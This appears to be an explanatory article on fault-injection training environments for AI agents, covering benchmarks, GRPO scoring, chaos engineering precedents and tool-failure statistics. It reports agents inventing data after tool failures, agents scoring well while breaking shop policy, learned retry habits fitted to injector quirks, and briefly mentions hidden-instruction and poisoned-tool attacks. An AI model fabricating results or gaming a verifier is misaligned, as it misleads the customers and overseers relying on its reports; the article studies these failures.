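# Fault injection and perturbation curricula in the training of AI agents

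## What is a fault-injecting training environment?

A fault-injecting training environment is a simulation that deliberately makes some of an AI agent's tools fail while the agent attempts tasks. An agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a search, a database query or a payment, and reading the results. Developers usually train agents in environments where every tool works, then deploy them where tools time out or return corrupted data and where tool interfaces change. Injecting faults during training is meant to narrow that difference.

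A customer of an online shop writes to change the delivery address on an order, and the agent calls the tool that looks up orders. Instead of the order, it receives the line "Error: request timed out after 30s", which is the wording *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses for a simulated timeout. The agent can call the tool again or try another one, such as a tool that lists all of the customer's orders. It can give up and pass the customer to a human employee, which is right if no other route exists and wasteful if one does. Or it can invent the contents of the order and carry on. In *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026), a workbench for testing agents against broken tools, an agent passes the timeout scenarios only if it acknowledges the failure and fabricates nothing.

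Bench2Robust, a framework that adds tool failures to existing benchmarks, contains real episodes of this kind. In one task, a customer wanted an address changed, an item exchanged and a second order cancelled. A model that Chen and colleagues trained with faults received a "too many requests" error from the customer lookup, immediately retried the call and finished all three jobs. The same model without that training completed the first two jobs, but it received a missing-field error when it looked up the order to cancel, and it transferred the customer to a human without cancelling the order. The two attempts met different faults at different points, so they illustrate the behaviour but are weak evidence about the effect of the training.

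### Task, tools, state, verifier

A training environment has a task, a set of tools, a state that the tools read and change, and a verifier, which is the program or model that checks the outcome and assigns a score. The terminology is not fully settled. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and environment-building startups for a newsletter from the research institute Epoch AI, and found the boundary between "environment" and "task" unclear. Prime Intellect's *Overview* of an environment library, in a version the company is now retiring, lists a dataset of tasks, a "harness" that holds the tools, and a scoring rule as the parts of an environment.

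*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) illustrates these parts with a simulated shop. The shop's database holds 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the agent has 15 tools, seven of which write to the database. The agent also receives a policy document, with rules such as a limit of one exchange per delivered order. A second language model plays the customer from instructions that the agent never sees. When the conversation ends, the verifier compares the database with the one correct final version and searches the agent's messages for the facts the customer needed. The score is 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise. In one task, the database must show the return of a single water bottle and no other change, and the messages must contain the amounts 54.04 and 41.64, but the agent can reach that result by any route. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can score 1 even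 if it breaks the policy by issuing the return without first asking the customer to confirm.

Later environments have roughly the same parts. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) presents a sandbox of business workflows in which each case has initial records, an operating policy, a simulated user, and checks that reject missing, wrong or extra changes. In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) automatically generated 557 environments, each with a database, tools that had passed their tests, and verifiers.

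τ-bench began as a test of agents, but a benchmark becomes a training environment once a developer sets some of its tasks aside for practice. Its successor τ²-bench, which has since appeared in a corrected version as τ³-bench according to *ARGUS* (2026), a paper on simulated users, supplies 114 of the 1,339 retail tasks in Bench2Robust. Chen and colleagues train on 937 of the 1,339 and keep 402 for testing.

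The tools in the original shop are ordinary Python functions, and the same call on the same database always has the same effect. A call can return an error if the agent supplies a payment method that the customer does not have, but never because a server is down. Fault injection adds errors that the agent did not cause. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of error recovery, makes the same distinction between test suites that inject errors and those that start from the agent's own mistakes.

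### How a score changes the model

An episode is one attempt at one task from start to finish, and an episode generated for training is called a rollout. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many rollouts, the verifier scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the behaviour in high-scoring rollouts more likely. "With verifiable rewards" means that the score comes from checking the result against the task's requirements, as in the shop's database comparison.

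The usual algorithm in this field is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), or a close relative of it. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, whose training method has the name NoisyAgent, set out its central quantity for agents. The model attempts the same task several times. Each rollout i then receives an advantage, which is its reward minus the mean reward of the group, divided by the group's standard deviation:

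Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Suppose the agent tries the address change eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The algorithm raises the probability of the text the agent wrote in the two successes, including tool calls, and lowers it for the six failures. It also caps how much any one update can gain from a shift in probability. Rarer successes count for more, so if only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +2.65.

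The formula assigns one advantage to the whole rollout, so if an episode goes wrong after a sensible retry, the retry is discouraged along with everything else. If all rollouts in a group score the same, as when a fault makes the task impossible every time, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks on which the model succeeds at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts. A rollout with a broken lookup tool is less likely to succeed than one with a working tool, so comparing the two can be unfair, and designers disagree on whether clean and faulty rollouts should share a mean.

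The model is not trained to predict the text of the fault. Dong and colleagues mask tool replies and simulated user messages so that only the agent's own words contribute to the update. The model learns to respond to a timeout message without learning to generate one.

### Where a perturbation can enter

A perturbation is any deliberate change to what the agent sees or to how its environment behaves. Researchers identify where a perturbation acts using a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of an agent acting on a system it can only partly observe. The system has a hidden state, which for the shop includes the database, the customer's real wishes and the health of every server. The agent receives an observation and chooses an action. A transition rule then produces the next state from the current state and that action, and a reward function scores the result.

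*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sorts 22 perturbations by the part of this model that they disturb. Some change what the agent reads, for instance by adding a typing error to the customer's message or rewording a tool's description. Others change which tools it can choose from, for instance by adding a second tool with the same name and the wrong parameters. A further group changes what happens after a call, so that the first attempt returns a timeout or a server error. There is also a "reward" category, for misleading names and advertised costs or response times that steer the choice between similar tools. The label is a little confusing, since these perturbations change text that the agent reads and do not change the rule for a correct answer.

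A fault is a perturbation that makes a tool malfunction, and it takes effect after a call. An explicit fault gives a visible sign of failure, typically an error message. A silent fault returns output that looks valid but is wrong, stale or incomplete, such as a delivered order whose status reads "pending". In Bench2Robust, the two also affect the hidden state differently. Under an explicit fault, the call does not run, so the state does not change and the agent receives only a message. Under a silent fault, the call runs normally and the injector corrupts the reply.

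This makes a retry after a timeout harmless in Bench2Robust, because the first request did nothing. In a real system, a payment server may complete the charge but lose the confirmation, and a retry could then charge the customer twice. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they do not simulate requests that fail after partly taking effect. UndoBench, an earlier benchmark that *SecondChance* describes, comes closer to simulating such failures by dropping the acknowledgement of calls that change the state.

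### What the injector does on each call

The injector is the software layer between the agent and its tools that controls when faults occur and produces them. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, built one for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Their injector acts as the tool server to the agent and as the agent to the real server, so neither has to be modified. They use it for testing, but an injector in the same position can also be used for training.

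The injector handles each tool call, a structured request from the agent to a program, in four steps. It first observes the tool's name, the arguments and the context. It then decides whether to inject a fault and, if so, which one. Next, it alters the exchange or lets it through unchanged. Finally, it records what it did.

The decision to inject a fault can be a single random draw. In *Agent-Reflex*, every tool reply has the same fixed probability of being replaced by an error that suits the tool. Bench2Robust uses a longer procedure. The injector first checks whether the tool is on a list of tools blocked for the whole episode, and if so returns a failure. Otherwise it checks two limits: at most five random faults per episode and at most two in a row on the same tool. If both allow a fault, it draws from a fixed distribution in which 60% of calls stay clean, 6% time out, and the rest are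 spread over eight other faults. At that rate, about 0.6% of episodes with ten calls to unblocked tools would have no faults. Chen and colleagues describe the setting as a severe stress test, not an estimate of real failure rates.

The injector can produce a timeout or an error without contacting the real tool, but to corrupt data it has to forward the call, wait for the true answer and edit it. Iannillo and colleagues let the experimenter set three things independently: the kind of fault, the tools it applies to and how long it lasts. A transient fault disappears on retry, while a persistent one lasts for the episode. Duration affects solvability, which is whether the task can still be completed once the fault is in place. If the order lookup times out transiently, the agent can still change the address, but if the timeout is persistent, it can do so only if another tool can supply the same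 information.

Developers may also change the settings during training according to a rule called a curriculum. They may reserve one class of faults, called a held-out fault family, only for testing.

Without a record of the injected faults, a result is hard to interpret. In the experiment of Iannillo and colleagues, 55 of 450 runs with the injector switched on met no fault, at least 17 of them because the agent answered without calling a tool. Only the log distinguishes such runs from those in which the agent coped with a fault. Repeating a run exactly is harder than logging it, because a random seed fixes the injector's choices only for a given history of calls. Two rollouts with the same seed diverge as soon as the agent acts differently. AgentCheck allows a closer comparison by storing the replies from a clean run and replaying them with exactly one changed, although calls that did not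 occur in the clean run have to go to the live tools.

Engineers who study dependable systems distinguish a fault, the underlying cause, from a failure, the wrong behaviour that a client notices. An injector of this kind imitates only the visible failure and breaks nothing inside the server. To the agent, though, a failing server is an external fault, which is how the word entered the training literature.

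### Harder tasks, attacks and broken hardware

An injected fault leaves the request and the correct final database unchanged but makes the steps between them less reliable. A harder task changes the request itself, so that the customer wants three orders changed instead of one, or wants the cheapest of several exchanges worked out. NoisyAgent, by Chen and colleagues, alters the simulated user's manner and the tool replies but preserves the task's objective. Because the objective stays fixed, one can measure a robustness gap, which is the success rate on clean episodes minus the success rate on the same tasks with perturbations, in percentage points. Agents without special training usually show a clear gap. The distinction between injecting faults and making a task harder is not perfectly sharp. NoisyAgent calls noise an implicit way of adding difficulty, and a fault that blocks every route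 changes the right outcome from a completed order to an honest refusal.

An attack, such as a poisoned tool description or a hidden instruction in an invoice, is designed to make the agent leak data or spend money, and the attacker can revise it when it fails. Faults such as timeouts have no intent behind them. Iannillo and colleagues exclude attacks from their study for this reason and limit it to common production problems. Mazumder and Lia include both in one suite, which covers timeouts, stale data, hidden instructions and data theft. Combining them is technically easy because the same layer can deliver a false reply of any origin, but the agent has to learn a different response to each. It should look for another way to get the information after a timeout, but ignore a hidden instruction.

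Fault injection also has an older meaning in work on chips and neural networks, where engineers flip bits in a model's stored weights or disturb the hardware's arithmetic to see how much the outputs degrade. Remedies for those faults include error-correcting memory and redundant computation. A fault-injecting training environment leaves the model intact and introduces faults in its surroundings, so the remedy under study is for the model to make better decisions about what to do next.

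The idea has two precedents outside language models. Chaos engineering means deliberately causing failures in a running software system, often the live one, to test whether it withstands them. Domain randomization, from robotics, means training across many simulators with randomly varied textures, masses or friction, so that the real world falls within the range of variation.

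## What do chaos engineering and software fault injection offer agent training?

Engineers deliberately broke software for decades before anyone used broken tools to train language models. Early fault injection tools imitated hardware errors in a processor or its memory without special equipment, according to *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026), a study of communication faults between agents. *Assessing Dependability with Software Fault Injection* (Natella, Cotroneo and Madeira, 2016) surveys another approach, in which testers plant bugs in the programs themselves to anticipate the worst that faulty software could cause. A tester might delete a safety check from one component and see whether the others contain the damage.

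Netflix took the practice into production, the live system that serves customers. Its Chaos Monkey program shuts down randomly chosen virtual machines that run the company's services, but only during working hours, so that engineers can respond quickly if a service fails. Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017), in *Chaos Engineering*, explain that Netflix wanted to push its engineers to design services that survive the loss of a machine, and report that all of them now do so routinely. Netflix later simulated the loss of an entire Amazon data-centre region, in exercises called Chaos Kong, and made chosen requests between services fail, which it calls Failure Injection Testing (FIT). The account comes from Netflix's own staff and gives no before-and-after outage figures.

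### A chaos experiment step by step

Experimenters first choose a steady state, a measurable output that indicates normal behaviour. Netflix counts how many users start a video each second, a number that changes slowly and predictably over the day. Basiri and colleagues prefer such a measure to processor load or database speed because a service can slow down or fail without any customer noticing. *ChaosEater* (2025), a system in which language models run the whole procedure, instead requires each steady state to concern a single component, such as its error rate or its number of running copies. A measure that narrow is easier to script, but it can change when no user has a problem.

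The next step is to form a hypothesis about the steady state. Netflix has a bookmark service that records where a viewer stopped watching. If it fails, the interface can start the video from the beginning, so the hypothesis is that a bookmark failure will leave the number of video starts roughly unchanged.

The experimenters then pick a realistic fault, often one that contributed to an earlier outage. They also limit the harm it could do to customers, a precaution usually called "blast radius control" (*Chaos Engineering of Ethereum Blockchain Clients*, 2021). In the bookmark example, Basiri and colleagues select a small percentage of users and split them into two groups. Every bookmark request fails for the experimental group, while the service works normally for the control group. After some time the experimenters compare video starts in the two groups, and they may stop early if internal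 measurements show trouble.

If the numbers match, confidence in the system rises. If they differ, the developers get a report and have to fix the error-handling code (*A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling*, 2018).

Much of this applies directly to agents. The success rate on clean tasks can serve as the steady state, and the robustness gap is the difference between the control and experimental groups. An agent experiment can use the same tasks in both groups, whereas Netflix has to compare different users.

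### Choosing combinations of faults

A large system can fail in so many ways that nobody can test them all. Choosing faults at random is simple but seldom triggers a failure that requires two or three particular faults together. Experts can choose better, but they need to study every service first, and their knowledge is hard to pass on. Researchers have looked for more systematic methods, including learned fault generators in recent work on agents.

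*FATE and DESTINI* (Gunawi, Do and colleagues, 2011) presents a framework for testing how cloud storage systems handle combinations of failures. One of the systems tested was HDFS, which keeps copies of each block of a file on several machines. FATE, the part that injects failures, assigns an identifier to each possible failure at each point where the program reads or writes to a disk or network. It then works through combinations of one, two and three identifiers, and has run more than 40,000 of them.

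The number of runs needed grows quickly. FATE needed 1,199 runs and more than two hours to test one HDFS operation, even when it injected only machine crashes during disk access, with two crashes per run. Of those runs, 116 failed, and the developers traced all the failures to three bugs.

Gunawi and colleagues reduce the repetition by grouping failures that trigger the same recovery behaviour. Suppose four failures, A to D, can each start a recovery. After A or B, the only possible second failure is E, while after C or D it can be E or F. Brute force requires testing six pairs, but FATE treats A and B as equivalent, and C and D as equivalent, so it runs only AE, CE and CF. The shortcut isn't guaranteed to find every bug, but in their experience it found all the bugs that brute force did, about ten times faster.

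DESTINI, the other half of the framework, checks whether the system recovered correctly. If a client is writing a block to three machines and the third crashes during the transfer, the two survivors should each end up with a valid copy. The expected result depends on which failure occurred and when. The check also has to wait until the write is complete, since a system may temporarily break rules while it recovers. The developers wrote 74 such checks, typically about five lines long, and found 16 new bugs. Verifying an agent's work is difficult in the same way when a fault changes what the agent can reasonably achieve.

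### Working backwards from success

Lineage-driven fault injection starts from a successful run and identifies what made it succeed. *Lineage-driven Fault Injection* (Alvaro, Rosen and Hellerstein, 2015) introduced the method, and *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale* (Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues, 2016) adapted it to Netflix. The method's premise is that a system tolerates faults by having more than one way to reach the same result, so a set of faults is worth testing only if it blocks every known way.

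A simplified version of their Netflix case has four components. A viewer opens the application, which needs a list of films. The request passes through a gateway, which normally gets the list from a cache. If the cache is down, the gateway compiles the list from a profile service and a catalogue. So the list appears if

gateway AND (cache OR (profile service AND catalogue))

The tester does not know this formula at the start and has to discover it:

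| Components disabled | Result | What the tester learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | List appears | The gateway and cache are enough |
| Gateway | Error | There is no way around the gateway |
| Cache | List appears | The profile service and catalogue can replace the cache |
| Cache and profile service | Error | The replacement needs the profile service |
| Cache and catalogue | Error | The replacement needs the catalogue |

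After the clean run, only the gateway and the cache are worth disabling, because the other two components were not used. Disabling the cache reveals the alternative route, so later tests that disable the cache must also disable part of that route. Disabling the profile service alone would be pointless, since the cache would still supply the list. The four components can fail in 15 combinations, and four experiments are enough to determine the outcome of all of them, assuming that the system behaves the same way each time and that additional failures never repair anything. In larger systems, a program converts the known routes into a logical formula and solves it for sets of faults that break every route.

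At Netflix, the real version of this request involved dozens of services and hundreds of places where a fault could occur. Alvaro and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would have taken about 2¹⁰⁰ experiments. Their method covered the possibilities in just under 200 experiments and found 11 new critical failures, several of which required a combination of faults. The comparison with 2¹⁰⁰ slightly overstates the method's advantage, since no one would attempt an exhaustive search, and the Netflix results do not include a random search with the same budget.

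The same reasoning could apply to the shop agent whose order lookup times out. A clean episode shows that the agent used the lookup. If a second episode succeeds without it because the agent listed all of the customer's orders instead, a harder test would disable both tools. But an agent may find the second route on one attempt and miss it on the next. Alvaro and Tymon, in *Abstracting the Geniuses Away from Failure Testing*, already count the assumption of repeatable behaviour as a weakness for ordinary distributed systems, where timing varies, and the weakness is greater for a language model. It would help to distinguish the routes that the tools make possible from those the agent happens to take, because a fault that blocks every possible route makes the task unsolvable, whereas the agent can learn from one that blocks only its usual route.

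### Do injected faults resemble real ones?

Fault representativeness is the degree to which injected faults resemble those that occur in the field. Natella and colleagues describe it, along with efficiency and usability, as a goal that has shaped the development of injection methods. *Achieving Representative Faultloads in Software Fault Injection* (Natella, 2011) is a doctoral thesis on the subject. A "faultload" is the set of faults used in an experiment.

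Realistic-looking bugs can still be unrepresentative. If routine tests would catch a bug before release, planting it in a finished product reveals little about how that product will fail. The bugs that matter are residual faults, which testing missed. Lanzaro, Natella and colleagues point out that residual faults can surface when developers reuse a component under new operating conditions. Agents create such conditions when they call tools that programmers wrote for other software, with arguments and in sequences that the programmers did not expect.

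Studies of real failures give some guidance on what to inject. Basiri and colleagues cite a study of distributed data systems, which drew on a random sample of 198 failures according to the university lecture course *Programming Distributed Systems* (Bieniusa, 2019). In that study, 92% of catastrophic failures resulted from incorrect handling of non-fatal errors, so ordinary errors deserve attention.

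Gunawi and colleagues reviewed more than 1,300 HDFS issue reports from four years and found 91 serious recovery problems caused by hardware failures. Most of the system's protocols anticipated some failures, but not all the possible ones. Apart from five reports the researchers had submitted themselves, only three involved multiple failures, and these mostly came from live use. However, Basiri and colleagues note that many failures need a combination of events, and such failures are the hardest to reproduce and report. A faultload copied from past incident reports will therefore contain too few of them.

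Alvaro and Tymon doubt that imitating every kind of fault is worthwhile. Whatever goes wrong inside a service, its caller sees an explicit error, a corrupted response or a delay. They argue that ordinary unit tests can cover the first two, and conjecture that injecting only delays, at the boundaries between components, would expose most of the remaining bugs. The focus on what the caller sees suits agents well, because an injector has to reproduce only what the agent can observe. However, relying on unit tests and injected delays suits them poorly. A program handles a malformed reply in a particular branch of code, which a unit test can exercise, but a language model interprets each reply afresh, and a plausible wrong value may mislead it in one context and not in another. In experiments by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 20.7% of the failures with complete detection records gave no immediate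 warning sign, and the share was 76.2% when part of a message's content was missing.

How often a fault occurs also matters more in training than in testing. A tester can inject a fault that occurs once a year and still learn whether the system survives it. In training, the fault rate influences which habits earn reward. If 40% of tool calls misbehave, as in Bench2Robust, checking every reply against a second source may well be worthwhile, but the same habit would waste time on tools that almost always work. Only production data can show how closely an agent's training faults match the failures it will meet.

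### Methods that carry over

Injecting faults at an interface is the easiest practice to adopt. FATE inserts faults between the program and the library that handles disks and networks, so developers barely have to change the program. FIT injects faults into individual requests, so Netflix can confine a fault to a few users. The agent injector of Iannillo and colleagues also works at an interface.

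However, an injector can disturb more than its target. VALU3S's *Software-implemented fault injection*, an entry in a research project's repository of testing methods, warns that an intrusive tool may skew the results. Alvaro and colleagues found that some of their faults also stopped customers' devices from reporting errors, so they treated a missing report as a failure. They could not rely on the services' own status codes either, because some requests returned "200 OK", the standard code for success, when the customer saw an error. Likewise, the verifier in an agent environment should not depend on a tool that the injector can break.

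Zhou, Zhang and colleagues send their clean control runs through the same interceptor as the faulty ones, with instructions to change nothing, so that any effect of the interceptor itself is present in both. They also confirm that each scheduled fault reached its target. Of more than 29,000 executions, including clean runs, they counted 15,882 in which a fault took effect.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, studied interrupted tool calls, such as an update to a support ticket whose confirmation never arrives, and logged every change on the receiving system separately from the agent software's own log. Of the 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems, 4,000 were clean controls. When the software crashed and repeated a request, three simple designs each duplicated the action in 117 of 200 cases. The full design, which gave every action a permanent identifier and checked the receiving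 system after a crash, produced no duplicates. Without the check, this design still produced no duplicates, but in all 100 cases where the crash came just after the action, the software could not determine whether the action had happened. The study is a preprint with constructed cases and a small test database, so its rates are weak evidence about real services. But it shows that the surrounding software can prevent some failures outright, and there is little reason to train a model to handle those by judgement.

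Replay is easier in a training environment than at Netflix, because a training environment can restore its database and start again with the same random seed. Alvaro and colleagues could not replay a Netflix customer's request exactly, because the services' data and software kept changing and the request itself could alter the data. Instead, they treated all requests that used the same set of services as repeats of one another. Xu went further and removed the model's randomness altogether by reusing 96 stored model responses in every configuration. That works for testing the software around a model, but not for training, where the model's reaction to the fault has to change.

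The chaos engineering principle of experimenting in production has no good equivalent in agent training. Basiri and colleagues recommend it even when a complete test copy of the system exists, because no copy reproduces everything. An agent in training produces thousands of rollouts, many of them bad, and few companies would let it practise refunds on real customers. Training in simulation keeps failures away from real customers and systems but gives up the realism that made chaos experiments persuasive.

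### Repairing a defect and training a policy

Alvaro and Tymon stress that when a chaos experiment fails, the programmers' work has only begun, because they must compare good and bad runs to find the cause. Bieniusa gives an example in which each failure helps the programmer understand the problem better and leads to a different design. A program sends a message to a group of computers, and an adversary defeats the first version by dropping the message. The programmer makes the sender repeat it, so the adversary crashes the sender. In the final version, every computer that has received the message passes it on, and the adversary can no longer defeat the program.

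Reinforcement learning does not diagnose the causes of failure. FATE's 116 failed runs led engineers to three bugs, but a training algorithm would receive 116 low scores with no indication that they had three causes. GRPO makes the actions in successful rollouts more likely, whatever the reason for their success. A passed test gives engineers confidence, and in the lineage method it rules out further experiments, but a group of rollouts that all succeed teaches the model nothing.

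Chaos Monkey may be the closest precedent for training, because it changed people's habits as well as exposing defects. Engineers who expected random shutdowns built services that could survive them. They also knew that the shutdowns stood in for real failures, so they would have had no reason to design a service that survived only during business hours, when Chaos Monkey ran. An optimizer lacks this knowledge, so it can adapt the policy, the model's way of choosing actions, to accidental features of the injector.

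Bench2Robust injects at most two random faults in a row on the same tool, so the third attempt is always fault-free unless the tool is blocked for the whole episode. Retries after a timeout are also harmless there, which makes "try three times" an excellent rule for any tool in the benchmark. The rule doesn't help during a ten-minute outage, and with a real payment service it could lead to repeated charges. An engineer who saw it in a program would ask why the number was three, but training reinforces the rule simply because it earns a higher score.

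## Which faults do tools produce, and which do agents handle badly?

Trying a tool three times works if a server recovers within seconds, but it cannot renew an expired password or correct a reply that contains last week's prices. The right response depends on why the tool failed, so designers of training environments need to know which faults tools produce and how often. They also need to know which faults agents already handle well, because a model learns little from practising those.

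### Visibility, duration and point of entry

An explicit fault announces itself and a silent one does not. A transient fault disappears on retry and a persistent one lasts for the episode. The two distinctions are independent, and together they go a long way towards determining the right response:

| | Transient | Persistent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit | A database reports that it is locked. The agent should try again shortly. | The operating system denies access to a file. The agent should find the data elsewhere or report that it is unavailable. |
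| Silent | One reply to a query omits half the rows. A second query would reveal the gap, but nothing prompts the agent to make one. | A cache returns last week's price on every call. Only another source or a suspicious date can expose the error. |

Studies use "transient" to mean different things. In Zhou and colleagues' AgentRobustBench, the tool fails exactly once, so a single correct retry always earns full marks. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), each retry succeeds with a probability of 0.5, so three retries are enough in 87.5% of cases. Iannillo and colleagues also distinguish intermittent faults, which come and go in bursts.

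Faults also differ in where they enter the exchange between agent and tools. Zhou and colleagues link each of their 22 perturbations to a published study or to an issue on GitHub, the site where many programmers share code and report bugs. The issues supply an example for each point of entry:

- **Observation**, the text that the agent reads. The description of a parameter in a Grafana log tool listed "1h ago" as the default. Agents sent exactly that text, and the tool could not parse it.
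- **Choice of tools.** Two servers registered a tool under the same name, and OpenAI's software for building agents hung indefinitely.
- **Tool metadata**, such as names, descriptions and advertised costs. A tool for the network database NetBox had a misleading description of its filter, and it returned every record instead of the ones the agent wanted.
- **Execution.** LangChain, a popular library for building agents, set no time limit by default, so an agent could wait forever for a slow tool.

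The categories can overlap, as in the NetBox case, where a metadata fault led to a silent fault at execution. An issue report proves only that a failure happened at least once, and some of the evidence fits its category only loosely. The evidence for server errors, for instance, is a language-model server that disconnected during a benchmark run, which is not a tool failure.

### How often tools fail

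Dong and colleagues logged every reply that tools gave agents on nine public benchmarks, including τ³-bench and a legal benchmark from the company Harvey. Of the 177,700 replies, 24,510 (about 14%) were errors. If each call failed independently at that rate, about 23% of episodes with ten calls would have no errors. But errors probably cluster, because an agent that repeats a failing call gets several errors in a row.

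A language model grouped the errors by their wording into eight families:

| Family | Share | Response that Dong and colleagues recommend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Server or gateway unavailable | 33.6% | Retry with growing pauses, then switch to another endpoint |
| Authentication or permission | 17.9% | Renew the credentials, ask for authorization or escalate |
| Timeout | 14.7% | Check whether the state changed, then retry or narrow the request |
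| Resource missing | 10.5% | Verify the identifier or search for the resource |
| Invalid argument | 10.2% | Correct the request before retrying |
| Generic execution error | 8.3% | Inspect the message and choose a specific remedy |
| Rate limit | 4.5% | Wait, combine requests or use another provider |
| Network connection | 0.3% | Treat as temporary unless it recurs |

The shares are fractions of pattern matches, and one error could match several families, so they are not exact proportions of errors. The families also mix tool failures with agent failures. Invalid arguments and requests for records that don't exist, which together account for about a fifth of the matches, are often the agent's own mistakes. The method starts from error messages, so it misses silent faults.

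Dong and colleagues inject faults from each of these families equally often, regardless of its share of the matches. Dropped network connections make up 0.3% of the matches but about an eighth of the injected faults. This gives the agent enough practice with rare faults but makes them seem more common than they are.

Iannillo and colleagues took their fault mix from bug reports instead. They collected 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public repositories of tool servers and classified them with GPT-4o. To check the classification, two researchers independently labeled a sample of 117 threads. Most threads did not describe a failure. Of the 13,824 that described a failure of clear type and duration, 71.2% concerned explicit errors, 19.1% wrong or malformed content without an error message, and 9.7% late or missing replies. The fault was permanent in 91.3% of cases and transient in under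 1%.

That is hard to reconcile with the benchmark logs, where unavailable servers, timeouts, rate limits and network errors make up 53% of the matches. These problems are often temporary, and the most likely explanation is that few people open a GitHub issue about a timeout that went away a second later. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this bias and describe their mix as a stress profile. The bug reports may also undercount silent faults, since users can't report a wrong value they never notice. Neither source measures how often tools fail in production, because the logs come from benchmark tools and the bug reports give the relative frequency of complaints.

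### Which perturbations cost the most

AgentRobustBench makes it possible to compare perturbations by point of entry, because Zhou and colleagues applied them to a common pool of 199 clean tasks from five earlier benchmarks. Each task requires one correct tool call. There are 3,522 perturbed versions, and a fixed program scores the answers. They tested 21 models, mostly open ones with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, along with OpenAI's o4-mini.

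Noisy text lowered every model's accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Adding confusing tools usually lowered it by 10 to 20 points, execution errors by about 30, and misleading metadata by about 40. The table gives clean accuracy in percent and the drops in points for three families of models and o4-mini. LoopTool and MUA-RL are models trained for tool use with reinforcement learning.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Noisy text | Confusing tools | Misleading metadata | Execution error |
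| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.3 | 1.9 | 17.1 | 40.9 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.9 | 3.9 | 14.3 | 46.4 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.4 | 2.4 | 10.4 | 36.6 | 37.7 |
| LoopTool-8B | 71.4 | 4.9 | 17.3 | 42.9 | 29.6 |
| LoopTool-32B | 77.9 | 3.4 | 12.0 | 50.9 | 39.6 |
| MUA-RL-8B | 67.8 | 2.3 | 15.6 | 40.1 | 22.9 |
| MUA-RL-14B | 62.8 | 1.1 | 9.0 | 33.4 | 20.2 |
| MUA-RL-32B | 68.3 | 2.8 | −1.0 | 39.7 | 21.8 |
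| o4-mini | 70.9 | 4.9 | 15.7 | 32.6 | 27.6 |

The small effect of noisy text is unsurprising. A language model can already handle a request to "Find teh type of gene mutaiton", so training on such requests can't improve it much.

In the typical metadata trap, the user asks for a cheap option, and a wrong tool has a name ending in "_Budget" but a description that lists a higher cost. Models tend to rely on the name. The largest losses came from versions in which the right tool has an abbreviated name, but some of the 40 points may reflect ambiguous tasks. In the example that Zhou and colleagues print, the correct answer changes from "mutation_type.find" to "mut_type.find", although the request expresses no preference for cost or speed.

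Agents mishandle execution errors in two ways. Zhou and colleagues examined 808 failures of a 3-billion-parameter model trained on clean tool use. In 53% of them, the model called a tool again but got the name or arguments wrong, typically by changing an argument slightly. In the other 47%, it made no call and often told the user to try again later.

The benchmark gives no credit for telling the user about an error, even when the error is that the credentials are invalid or expired. Under Dong and colleagues' recommendations, asking for authorization would be sensible in that case, but retrying the same call would not. However, the scoring rule probably doesn't explain most of the drop, because the losses were similar for all six kinds of execution error, including timeouts, where retrying is plainly right.

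The results also suggest that training agents only with working tools, the usual practice, can make them worse at handling errors. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general model, loses 23.7 points of accuracy after an execution error, which leaves it at 37.1%. A version trained on clean tool use with reinforcement learning starts slightly higher but falls to 32.3%. A version trained with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, falls from 59.8% to about 2%. Reinforcement learning on clean tasks also raised the clean accuracy of two other small models and lowered their accuracy after an error. The declines in accuracy after an error under reinforcement learning are between one and five points and may be due to chance, but the collapse after supervised fine-tuning is not.

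AgentRobustBench has two important limits. Its tasks have a single turn, so an agent cannot ask a follow-up question and early mistakes cannot accumulate. Execution errors always occur on the first call and never recur, so the benchmark tests whether an agent retries once but not whether it knows when to stop.

AgentNoiseBench, which Ruipeng Wang and colleagues published in 2026, covers longer interactions. According to Dong and colleagues, it adds noise to conversations from τ²-bench and from VitaBench, whose tasks include food delivery and travel booking. Tool replies may be faulty, incomplete, misleading, redundant or wrong. Simulated users may be ambiguous, change the subject, contradict themselves, add irrelevant details or test the limits of what the agent will do. An agent succeeds only if its whole course of action stays valid, so a right answer reached by luck after the noise has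 misled the agent does not count. The 8-billion-parameter model that Dong and colleagues trained with injected faults scores 29.1 on this benchmark.

### Incomplete data and invented answers

None of AgentRobustBench's execution errors is silent. Kaynar and colleagues compared both kinds in a test environment with real files, databases and a local web server. It has 30 tasks, each with a known answer and an alternative route to it, and nine kinds of fault. Four agents completed 2,100 runs with faults. A language model then graded each final answer as correct, as fabricated, meaning that the agent presented a wrong or unsupported value as fact, or as an honest failure:

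| Agent | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

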